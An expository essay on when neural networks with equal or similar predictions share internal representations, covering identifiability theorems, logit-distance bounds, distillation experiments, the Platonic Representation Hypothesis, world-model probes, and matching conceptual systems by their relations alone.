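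Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that if two models with the same outputs and the same m give equal probabilities for every input, and one of them meets a diversity condition, then their last representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. Their earlier layers can be entirely different.

The proof compares each output with some fixed output y₀. Equal predictions mean equal log odds, so

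f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)),

where the primes mark the second model. This is one linear equation for each y. The diversity condition says that the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in enough directions to span all m dimensions, and that the representations f(x) do so too. One can therefore pick m outputs whose equations together determine f(x) from f′(x) by a linear map, the same for every x. The map is invertible because the representations f(x) span the whole space.

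Without diversity, part of the representation could be arbitrary. If "cat" and "fish" were the only outputs, Alice's second number would have no effect on her predictions, so it could be anything. The condition requires at least m + 1 outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models have more than enough outputs. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens, while its representation has at most thousands of dimensions.

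Researchers often test whether a network represents a concept by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If a probe can tell from Alice's representation whether a sentence is true, a different probe can do the same with Bob's, because the theorem implies that any weighted sum of her numbers is also a weighted sum of his.

### Close predictions with unlike representations

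This result also fails when the predictions are only close in KL divergence. In the channel example, Bob thought that what Alice expected was practically impossible. Here, the agents can expect the same outputs and disagree only about outputs that neither expects.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both almost certain that a photograph shows a cat. Alice gives "dog" a probability of 19 in a million and "truck" 1 in a million, and Bob does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is less than 0.0001 bits. Someone who saw only answers drawn at random from one of the two models would need about 13,000 such photographs, on average, to gain one bit of evidence about which model it was. If both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the divergence would be about a hundred times smaller. But the odds of "dog" against "truck" would still be 19 to 1 for Alice and 1 to 19 for Bob, and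 the linear equations determine the representation from these odds.

Nielsen and colleagues generalize this. In the first model, the lists g(y) are arrows of the same length ρ pointing in different directions, and each input's representation lies closest to the arrow for its most likely label. The second model assigns the same arrows to different labels. Each input's representation moves with its label's arrow and keeps the same angle to it. Both models therefore choose the same label for every input, but the labels have different neighbours. Cats might lie between dogs and horses in one model and between trucks and ships in the other. For some reassignments, no linear map takes one model's representations to the other's.

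As the arrows get longer, both models become more certain of the label they share, and the KL divergence goes to zero, but the representations of the inputs don't change. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulated pair of models, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The mean canonical correlation between the representations stayed at or below 0.001 throughout. This measure pairs the weighted sums in the two representations that correlate most strongly and averages their correlations, so it is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the representations.

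It follows that if each training input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks by repeatedly training ResNet18, an image network, to sort the pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, using a final representation of only two numbers. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, with average losses of 1.19 and 1.18 on test pictures, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

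This experiment shows that equally good networks can differ internally, but the two networks did not make nearly the same predictions. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.13 nats, almost as large as the loss. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes the arrangement of neighbours unusually important. So the experiment illustrates the rearrangement in the proof, but does not show that networks with very close predictions end up in different arrangements.

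A second experiment suggests that larger networks may be less prone to this. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane. The wider the networks were, the more similar their representations became. Their predictions also became closer, by a measure that gives weight to unlikely labels as well as likely ones.

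### Counting the unlikely outputs

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with a simpler measure of that kind. For each input, the measure shifts each model's logits so that they add up to zero. This gives the logarithm of each output's probability minus the average of those logarithms over all outputs. The squared logit distance between two models is the sum of the squared differences between their shifted logits, averaged over the inputs.

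The logit distance still measures predictive agreement, because it depends only on the models' predictions. Unlike KL divergence, it gives an error in the logarithm of a probability the same weight whether that probability is tiny or large. For the photograph of the cat, Alice's and Bob's logits differ by about 2.9 for "dog" and by the same amount in the opposite direction for "truck". The distance is therefore about 4.2, whether the two probabilities are a few in a million or a few in a billion.

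A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. Write d for the distance, m for the number of dimensions, and μ for the variance of one model's logits in whichever of the m directions they vary least. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ).

If d² is a tenth of mμ, for example, the mean correlation is at least 0.9. The guarantee is weak when some part of the representation hardly affects the logits, since μ is then small. Under a slightly stronger diversity condition, Nielsen and colleagues prove a similar bound on the error from translating with the linear map from the exact theorem.

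A bound also holds for concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept from Alice's representation, the best linear probe for Bob's representation has an error, measured by KL divergence, of at most a constant times d². The constant is large when the concept depends on directions that have little effect on Alice's predictions, so the bound is weaker for those concepts.

A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the divergence in nats. The reverse isn't true in general, but it holds if the probabilities can't get too small. If neither model ever gives an output a probability below some positive number τ, then

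d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence,

where log is the natural logarithm. (A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the models meets this condition.) This might seem to rescue KL divergence as a measure of agreement, but the factor is enormous. With 50,000 possible tokens, the smallest probability can't be more than 1/50,000. The logarithm of 1/50,000 is about −10.8, so the factor is at least 4 × 117 × 50,000, or about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 nats would allow d² to be as large as 23,000. If the least likely token had a probability of one in ten billion, the factor would be about 20 trillion. A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is the best possible up to logarithmic terms.

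This matters because language models usually learn by minimising a loss that differs from a KL divergence only by a constant. Training can therefore make the KL divergence between two models very small without making their representations similar. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that others have still found linear similarity between networks trained this way. They suggest that something else, perhaps the early stages of training, must contribute to it.

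### What students learn from a teacher

Engineers often train a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. They usually minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising the squared or absolute differences between the teacher's and student's logits. For each of three datasets, they trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students with each objective.

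The most informative dataset consists of artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher learned to represent both the class and the attribute in ten numbers, while the students learned only to match its predictions about the class. Nielsen and colleagues then tested how well linear probes could recover the attributes from each network's representation. Random guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

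| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The three students classify the birds equally well. But the student trained on KL divergence has lost almost all the information about the attributes that a linear probe could read, while the other two have kept most of it. They could keep it because 33 class logits are more than enough to determine ten numbers up to a linear map. The attributes affect the probabilities the teacher gives to the wrong classes, so a student that matches all the logits also learns information about the attributes.

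The other datasets gave similar results for the representations. On artificial data with seven labels, the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the students trained on KL divergence and above 0.99 for the others. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures of a hundred kinds of object, it was 0.52 for the students trained on KL divergence and about 0.77 for the others. All the CIFAR-100 students classified about 48 or 49 per cent of the pictures correctly, and their teachers classified 54 per cent correctly.

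On the birds and the artificial data, the students trained on logits had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the two groups differed in more than their representations. Part of the logit-trained students' advantage may therefore come from how well training works with each objective. Nielsen and colleagues did vary the size of the students' representations from two to ten numbers. The students trained on KL divergence soon matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but they did badly on the attributes at every size.

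A teacher's logits for very unlikely outputs may be noise, so a student that matches all the logits could learn the noise along with the concepts. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on language models, where the number of outputs best suits their theorems.

### Earlier layers

All these theorems about scored outputs concern only the last representation, which the model multiplies with g(y). Most of a network's computation happens in earlier layers, and two networks might compute the same last representation in different ways.

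*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, provided the later layers roughly preserve distances between inputs. If they preserved all distances exactly, two networks with the same outputs would also have the same distances between inputs in the earlier layer. Since distances determine a cloud of points up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, the two earlier representations would differ only in those ways. Real layers distort distances somewhat. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the two earlier representations still match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

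The error grows quickly at first. A distortion of 1 per cent gives an error of 0.14 times the constant, and 10 per cent gives 0.46 times. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test directly, although several common training techniques push networks towards it. When the error is small, independent component analysis can remove most of the remaining rotation, so that individual numbers in the two representations correspond. But the theorem requires the two networks to have exactly the same outputs, so it doesn't cover separately trained networks, whose predictions will always differ a little.

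## Do independently trained neural networks arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers usually compare separately trained networks that learned from the same data or score about equally well on a test. Neither condition ensures that the networks make the same predictions. Two networks trained on the same data can each score 90 per cent on a test, yet give different answers to as many as 20 per cent of the questions. Only a few experiments compare networks with nearly identical outputs, and these are the most informative about agents like Alice and Bob.

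### Which things are neighbours

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's view that a single reality lies behind the varied appearances of things.

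Huh and colleagues' best-known measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. A language model reads 1,024 captions, and a vision model sees the 1,024 matching pictures. For each caption and its picture, the measure takes the ten other captions with the closest representations in the language model and the ten other pictures with the closest representations in the vision model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap over all 1,024 pairs. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models tend to have higher scores.

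The two models are not predictively equivalent, because one is given no pictures and the other is given no captions. Their observables are related only because captions describe pictures. So none of the theorems about equal predictions implies that the scores should rise, which makes a rise more interesting.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike than they are. The first is that larger networks use more numbers to represent each item, which inflates scores on measures that compare the similarities among all the items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). With thousands of numbers per item and only 1,024 items, chance correlations add up, and even two sets of random noise score well above zero. The second is that researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of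 the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers, and so more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues pair each caption with a random picture and repeat the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For example, if the original score is 0.5 and this threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

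They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. So they devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connect all 1,024 items with the set of 1,023 links that has the smallest total length, then count the links that two networks share. Two unrelated networks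 would share about two. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agree more than chance would explain, and agreement generally increases with model size. The new measure shows that the relationship between performance and similarity extends beyond nearest-neighbour overlap, although *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) had described it as limited to that measure.

They then required the networks to agree on distances too. At one setting, a shared neighbour whose distance differs by 10 per cent between the two networks counts for a little over a third of a full match, and the average score falls to 39 per cent of its original value. If a difference of just 1 per cent has the same effect, the score falls to 6 per cent of the original. Both figures are about what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent, so even the lower one doesn't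 indicate almost total disagreement. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also shrinks as the requirement gets stricter. Larger models agree better than smaller ones about which items are related, but not much better about exactly how closely they are related.

By the neighbour measure, a vision model and a language model share the concept of a lighthouse if both put lighthouses near other lighthouses. The measure can't show why they do. The pictures might be neighbours because they show a tower against the sky, and the captions because they contain the same word. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state occurs in response to lighthouses and sometimes to seaside chimneys, correlations alone don't settle whether it represents lighthouses, or anything that is either a lighthouse or a seaside chimney.

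*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure but rejects the claim that the structure mirrors reality. It argues that representations can't converge to the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that the networks converge to a representation *of* the distribution, but they would have to specify which one, since many different sets of latent variables can produce the same distribution.

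### Translating between two views

A more demanding test is whether one network's representation can be computed from another's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Social-JEPA*, 2026) trained pairs of vision networks, with the two networks in each pair trained separately on different views of the same scenes. Each network learned to predict its own representation of the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. The researchers then fitted a linear map from one network's representation to the other's and tested it on new pairs of pictures. For toys photographed from directions 160 degrees apart, the map accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the second network's representation. For the front and rear cameras of a car, it accounted for 85 per cent, although their views barely overlap.

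Their explanation is that one can apply any invertible linear map to a network's representation and adjust the part that makes the predictions so that they stay just as accurate. This explains why two networks might differ by a linear map, but it doesn't rule out other differences. The theorem on linear identifiability doesn't rule them out either, because it applies only to networks that make equal predictions from the same inputs.

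Some of the other results are also reasons for caution. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the pictures, which destroys the objects in them, the linear map still accounted for 62 per cent of the variance. Perhaps the networks still agreed about simple properties such as overall brightness. The overlap of nearest neighbours fell much further, from 73 to 14 per cent, so it was more sensitive to the loss of the objects. The effect does not depend on this kind of training. On the pictures of toys, a method that learns by filling in missing pixels reached 88 per cent, and another method, MoCo v3, reached 99 per cent. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Zhang and colleagues report 87 per cent in one comparison and 49 per cent in another, so the strength of the effect there is unclear.

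A good linear map shows that one network's representation as a whole contains most of what is in the other's, but it doesn't match individual concepts. To do that, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a large dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were the same from one run to the next.

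This experiment used only one language model, so the differences between runs came from the tool used to describe its concepts, not from the concepts themselves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict its outputs. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare details of how a text is written, but as a group they tend to lie in the same subspaces every time. This resembles the rotated factors behind the pupils' test scores, which correspond as a pair but not one by one.

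### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with identical outputs. It studies small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so the finished picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network the same architecture and random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look the same.

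Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, because it too depends only on the pixel's position. In the evolved network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the last layer. Changing one weight of the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink. Similar changes to the trained network just distort the picture.

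Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to check whether the trained network had the same features along other axes, and didn't find them. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, so that the result wouldn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations of the skull, but the trained one didn't.

But the two networks may still be perfectly translatable in the sense of conditional entropy. Suppose some layer of the trained network gives a different pattern of activity for every pixel. That layer then determines the pixel's position, which in turn determines the activity of every neuron in the evolved network, including any neuron for the mouth. So the trained network has enough information to compute the concept of a mouth, but it doesn't organise its drawing around that concept.

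Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that this difference affects how much the networks forget when they learn something new. They taught both kinds of network to open the skull's mouth in small steps and then close it, and repeated this thirty times. The networks got feedback on only part of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network gradually ruined it.

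They also ran a simpler version with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. One network, built by hand, adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so a single weight can change the slope on both sides. Other networks learned the function from examples. The researchers then trained all the networks to change the slope from 1 to 1/4 and back, using only positive x. Errors for negative x grew much more slowly in the hand-built network than in the others.

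The advantage depends on the lesson, since both kinds of network forgot a lot when Lehman and Stanley painted an X on one side of the skull, which has nothing to do with the structure of a face. They also point out that there can be several good ways to organise the same outputs. For example, the graph of |x| between −1 and 1 could also be one piece of a repeating zigzag. A network organised around the zigzag might easily change its frequency, while the hand-built network easily changes the slope. So two well-organised networks with the same outputs could have different concepts.

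The evolved and trained networks are very nearly predictively equivalent if the observables are only the colours of the pixels, but not if they also include the colours each network would produce after further training. Similarly, in the fire and smoke example, Alice and Bob agreed until someone switched on a smoke machine.

How a network learns affects its internal organisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a network to be accurate and to have activity that a second network can easily compress. The resulting network draws nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its internal patterns are more regular. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds well-organised networks only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

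It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it had no single concept of addition. But GPT-3's predictions also differed from those of a model that adds correctly, so this is not an example of two models that behave identically but work differently inside.

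### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can also predict well without seeming to have the concepts a person would use for the task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on the turns in taxi routes through Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, the networks had to predict the next turn. Their top prediction was legal almost every time.

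Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned a map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The same idea, from Myhill and Nerode, defines the smallest machine for a task. All the networks did badly on this test. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the best network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

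The table compares networks trained on three kinds of route. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same kinds of network. The last column gives the share of intersections that they could identify from a network's activity at least 90 per cent of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when half the turns are random detours | Intersections identifiable from inside |
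|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 97% | 99.6% |

The three networks are not predictively equivalent to each other or to the real map, though they look equally good if one only checks whether the next turn is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network allows exactly the legal next turns after every legal route, it must also allow exactly the legal routes. None of their networks was perfect, and the mistakes were concentrated in unusual situations. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time with no detours, but only 69 per cent of the time when a random turn replaced its choice at 1 per cent of the steps.

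They give an extreme example of how misleading accuracy can be. In a simple game, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

But the test with equivalent routes measures only outputs, and it underestimated the network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network has a map and uses it. When they edited its activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new position. It makes mistakes because it represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns. When the taxi is still far from its destination late in a long route, which rarely happens in training, the pattern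 for its true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can dominate. In 94 of the pairs of routes that failed Vafa's test, the network had the right position after both routes but lost it while continuing from there.

The networks trained on shortest routes choose legal turns just as reliably in ordinary conditions, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections from the networks' activity. This result depends on the method, since Vafa and colleagues had identified the current intersection correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases, using a linear probe scored over all the positions on the test routes. A probe also can't show whether a network uses the information the probe finds, so the edits to the taxi's position are stronger evidence.

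*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) examines whether a network can predict orbits without the concept of force. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict orbits in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that already represented force should learn to predict it from few examples, but this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different law for different sets of data.

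The network had enough information to work out the direction of the force, because a planet's acceleration points in that direction and can be estimated from three successive positions. As with the skull, a quantity can be easy to compute from what a network stores yet play no part in how it learns. But this result doesn't show that networks of this type can't learn Newton's concepts. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that simple built-in biases and how much of the past the network can see help determine which account of the orbits it learns.

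### People and networks

Comparing networks with people is harder, because researchers can't retrain a person or edit a person's neurons one at a time. They can ask people which objects are most alike and look for a small number of dimensions that explain the answers. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies the same approach to networks that recognise objects in images. Many of the networks' dimensions are easy to interpret and seem to match human ones. But people rely mainly on meaning, such as what kind of thing an object is, while the networks rely mainly on visual properties.

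A person and a network can make the same similarity judgments for different reasons. When asked whether a lemon is more like a banana or a hammer, a person may choose the banana because both are fruit, while a network may choose it because both are yellow. A score based on their choices would count this as agreement. Distinguishing the two reasons would require asking about a yellow hammer or a green banana, and ordinary collections of photographs contain few yellow hammers.

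## Can two systems of concepts be matched by their relations alone?

Comparing a person's similarity judgments with a network's requires knowing which of their responses are to the same thing, such as a lemon. The linear maps between networks also depended on known pairs. Suppose instead that nobody knows which of Alice's concepts corresponds to which of Bob's. Alice rates how similar her concepts are to each other, and Bob does the same for his. A third person then has to find the right pairing from these two sets of ratings alone.

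### Four concepts and 24 pairings

Suppose Alice has the concepts dog, wolf, sheep and grass, and Bob has four concepts that he calls dax, fep, mip and wug. Each rates the similarity of every pair of their own concepts from 0 to 10. The table lists their ratings from highest to lowest.

| Alice's concepts | Similarity | Bob's concepts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 9 | fep, wug | 8 |
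| dog, sheep | 6 | dax, wug | 7 |
| wolf, sheep | 4 | dax, fep | 4 |
| sheep, grass | 3 | dax, mip | 3 |
| wolf, grass | 2 | fep, mip | 1 |
| dog, grass | 1 | mip, wug | 1 |

There are 24 ways to pair the concepts. Each pairing's score is the sum of the squared differences between Alice's and Bob's ratings for the six combinations. The pairing with the lowest score, 3, matches dog with wug, wolf with fep, sheep with dax, and grass with mip. The next best pairing swaps wolf and sheep and scores 13. So the ratings are enough to translate Bob's words, although they contain no information about what any word stands for.

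With 15 concepts there are about 1.3 trillion pairings, so a program can't try them all. Mathematicians call the problem of finding the pairing that best preserves the relations the quadratic assignment problem. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) treats matching pictures with words as a case of this problem, and reports that non-trivial matches are feasible but large-scale matching is still an open challenge.

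### Larger systems are easier to match

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) describe a program of this kind, which they wrote in response to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. Fodor and Lepore argue that if the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to all of a person's other concepts, then two people with different beliefs may have no concepts in common. Goldstone and Rogosky reply that concepts can correspond without being identical. Even if John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores, his concept of a mushroom may have the same place among his concepts as hers has among hers.

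Their program starts by giving a strength of about 0.5 to every possible match between one of John's concepts and one of Joan's. A match gets stronger when its two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts, and the distances to concepts that are already well matched count for more. It gets weaker when rival matches for the same concept get stronger. After a few thousand rounds, most strengths are close to 0 or 1.

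Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane and a copy with each point shifted slightly. The program did better with more points, because each additional point gives all the others another distance by which to tell them apart. With 0.3 per cent noise, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74 per cent of those with five and 92 per cent of those with 15.

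Even with only 0.6 per cent noise, the program found all 15 matches in just 17 per cent of the trials, although random guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts. Two people's concepts probably differ by much more than this amount of noise. At the same noise level, the program got 31 per cent of the individual matches right. Goldstone and Rogosky also tested it with a hint from outside the two systems, giving it one correct match at the start. Fixing that match alone would raise the figure to about 36 per cent, but the actual improvement was far larger because each correct match helps the program find others.

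In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love looked for the same effect in real data. They used information about which things tend to occur together to build one system of concepts from a huge collection of text and another from about nine million photographs. They then sampled thousands of ways to pair the concepts across the two systems and checked whether the more accurate pairings also preserved the similarities better. The correlation between a pairing's accuracy and how well it preserved the similarities was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

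Mistakenly exchanging two fruits lowered a pairing's score by 0.16 per cent on average, while exchanging concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31 per cent. Small systems were easier to align when they consisted of the words children learn first, or when Roads and Love added a third system based on sounds.

Roads and Love showed that the similarities contain information about the right pairing, but they didn't search for that pairing. Even with 59 concepts, some wrong pairings preserved the similarities better than the right one, so a search that found the highest-scoring pairing would have returned a wrong one. The photographs were also labeled with the things in them, so both systems started from categories people already had. However, they did get fairly good results with a network that had learned from pixels without labels.

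### Translation without a dictionary

Alexis Conneau and colleagues had already applied this idea to languages in 2018, with a method for translating words without a dictionary or translated texts. They represented each language's words as a cloud of points and looked for a way to lay one cloud over the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods typically relied on overlap between the two vocabularies. They wanted to translate between models that represent whole passages of text, even if the two models had represented no passage in common.

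A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Jha and colleagues gave two models different sets of a million passages each, drawn from the same collection, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the lists. The translator had to meet three requirements: a second network shouldn't be able to tell translated lists from genuine ones, translating a list there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve how similar passages are to each other. When they dropped the third requirement for one pair of models, the translator's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero.

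To measure accuracy, they translated the lists for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine lists belonged to the same passage. It did in 82 to 100 per cent of cases for models built on different underlying networks. The test shows little for the three models built on the same network, BERT, because their lists were already so compatible that even untranslated ones matched the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time.

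The translators did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. For models built on different networks, accuracy was 53 to 100 per cent on tweets, with only 800 candidates to choose from, and 1 to 60 per cent on medical records. So the match between two models may be very good for the topics it was fitted to and poor elsewhere. Jha and colleagues also had to train each translator several times and keep the best one.

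Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, calls the original method unstable and replaces it with one much closer to the puzzle about Bob's four words. Dar's program sorts each model's lists into clusters, then pairs the clusters by comparing the similarities within each model. It repeats this several times because a single attempt is often unreliable. It then uses the paired clusters to fit a linear map between the models. Dar reports that this method is at least as accurate as vec2vec, with about 60,000 passages instead of two million. If a linear map is enough, the two models differ by little more than the rotations that also relate the factors behind test scores.

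*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies unpaired translation to brain recordings. Across 56 pairings of one person's brain with another's, the translation picked out the right image 78 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when all the translations had to be consistent with each other.

### Systems that can be mapped onto themselves

Relations alone can't identify the correct matching if a system has a symmetry, a way to exchange its concepts that leaves all the similarities unchanged. Suppose Alice's four concepts are north, east, south and west. Neighbouring directions have a similarity of 5, and opposite ones have a similarity of 0. If Bob has the same concepts under other names, 8 of the 24 pairings fit perfectly, because the compass can be rotated to four positions, with or without flipping it over. If someone tells Alice which of Bob's words means north, two pairings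 remain, the correct one and one that swaps east and west, so she needs a second hint.

Xu and Kanan (2026) give a short general proof in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. Any pairing of Alice's concepts with Bob's can be turned into another by first exchanging Alice's concepts according to the symmetry. The exchange doesn't change any similarity in Alice's system, so the new pairing fits exactly as well as the original, however much data the researchers collect and however well they search.

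Colours are a good example because experimenters often space them evenly. In one standard model of colour, nine evenly spaced hues form a ring that looks the same after a ninth of a turn. When Xu and Kanan tried to match such a ring to a copy of itself, the average error was 0.64 times the distance across the ring, about what one would get by picking one of its symmetries at random. Using 64 times as much search reduced the error only to 0.62. Varying how vivid and how bright the colours are helps, but adding more hues to the ring doesn't.

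They confirmed this with 93 representations from image networks. For each representation, they split the network's units into two halves and matched the colours as represented by one half with the same colours as represented by the other. The pairing was badly wrong 75 per cent of the time with the nine evenly spaced hues, but only 2 per cent of the time with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetries.

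Exact symmetries are rare unless someone designs them. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove that there is only one correct way to align two models without paired examples if and only if the data have no symmetry, and that an arbitrarily small change to the data can remove any symmetry. For example, data spread evenly over a globe look the same after any rotation. If slightly more data gather around one city, they still look the same after any rotation about the axis through that city. A smaller cluster around a second city rules out those rotations, and the only symmetry left is the reflection that keeps both cities in place. A third cluster away from the plane of that reflection removes this symmetry too.

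But some training methods are designed to create symmetry. LeJEPA, for example, trains a network so that its representations follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Syrota and colleagues point out that two such distributions match equally well after any rotation, so ordinary distances between the representations can't show which rotation is right. Very small asymmetries may also be of little use in practice, since noise can hide them.

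### The inverted spectrum

The best-known symmetry problem is the inverted spectrum, which goes back to John Locke. Suppose that when Bob looks at a ripe tomato, he has the experience Alice has when she looks at grass, and vice versa. His other colour experiences are swapped to match. He learned the word "red" from tomatoes, as she did, so he calls them red. If the swap preserves all the similarities between colours, he will also sort colours as she does, and nothing he says or does will reveal the difference.

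This requires colour experience to have a symmetry, and in 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer argued that it isn't symmetrical enough for the simplest version of the story. Reversing the order of the rainbow, for example, wouldn't work because the purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue. If Bob's experiences of the two were exchanged, he would say that lemons are darker than blueberries.

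Palmer found three exchanges of colours that might go unnoticed. The first swaps red with green, the second swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third combines the first two. Even these may be noticed if our colour categories matter. The second exchange turns brown, which is roughly a dark yellow, into light blue. English speakers treat brown as a separate colour from yellow, but they usually think of light blue as a kind of blue.

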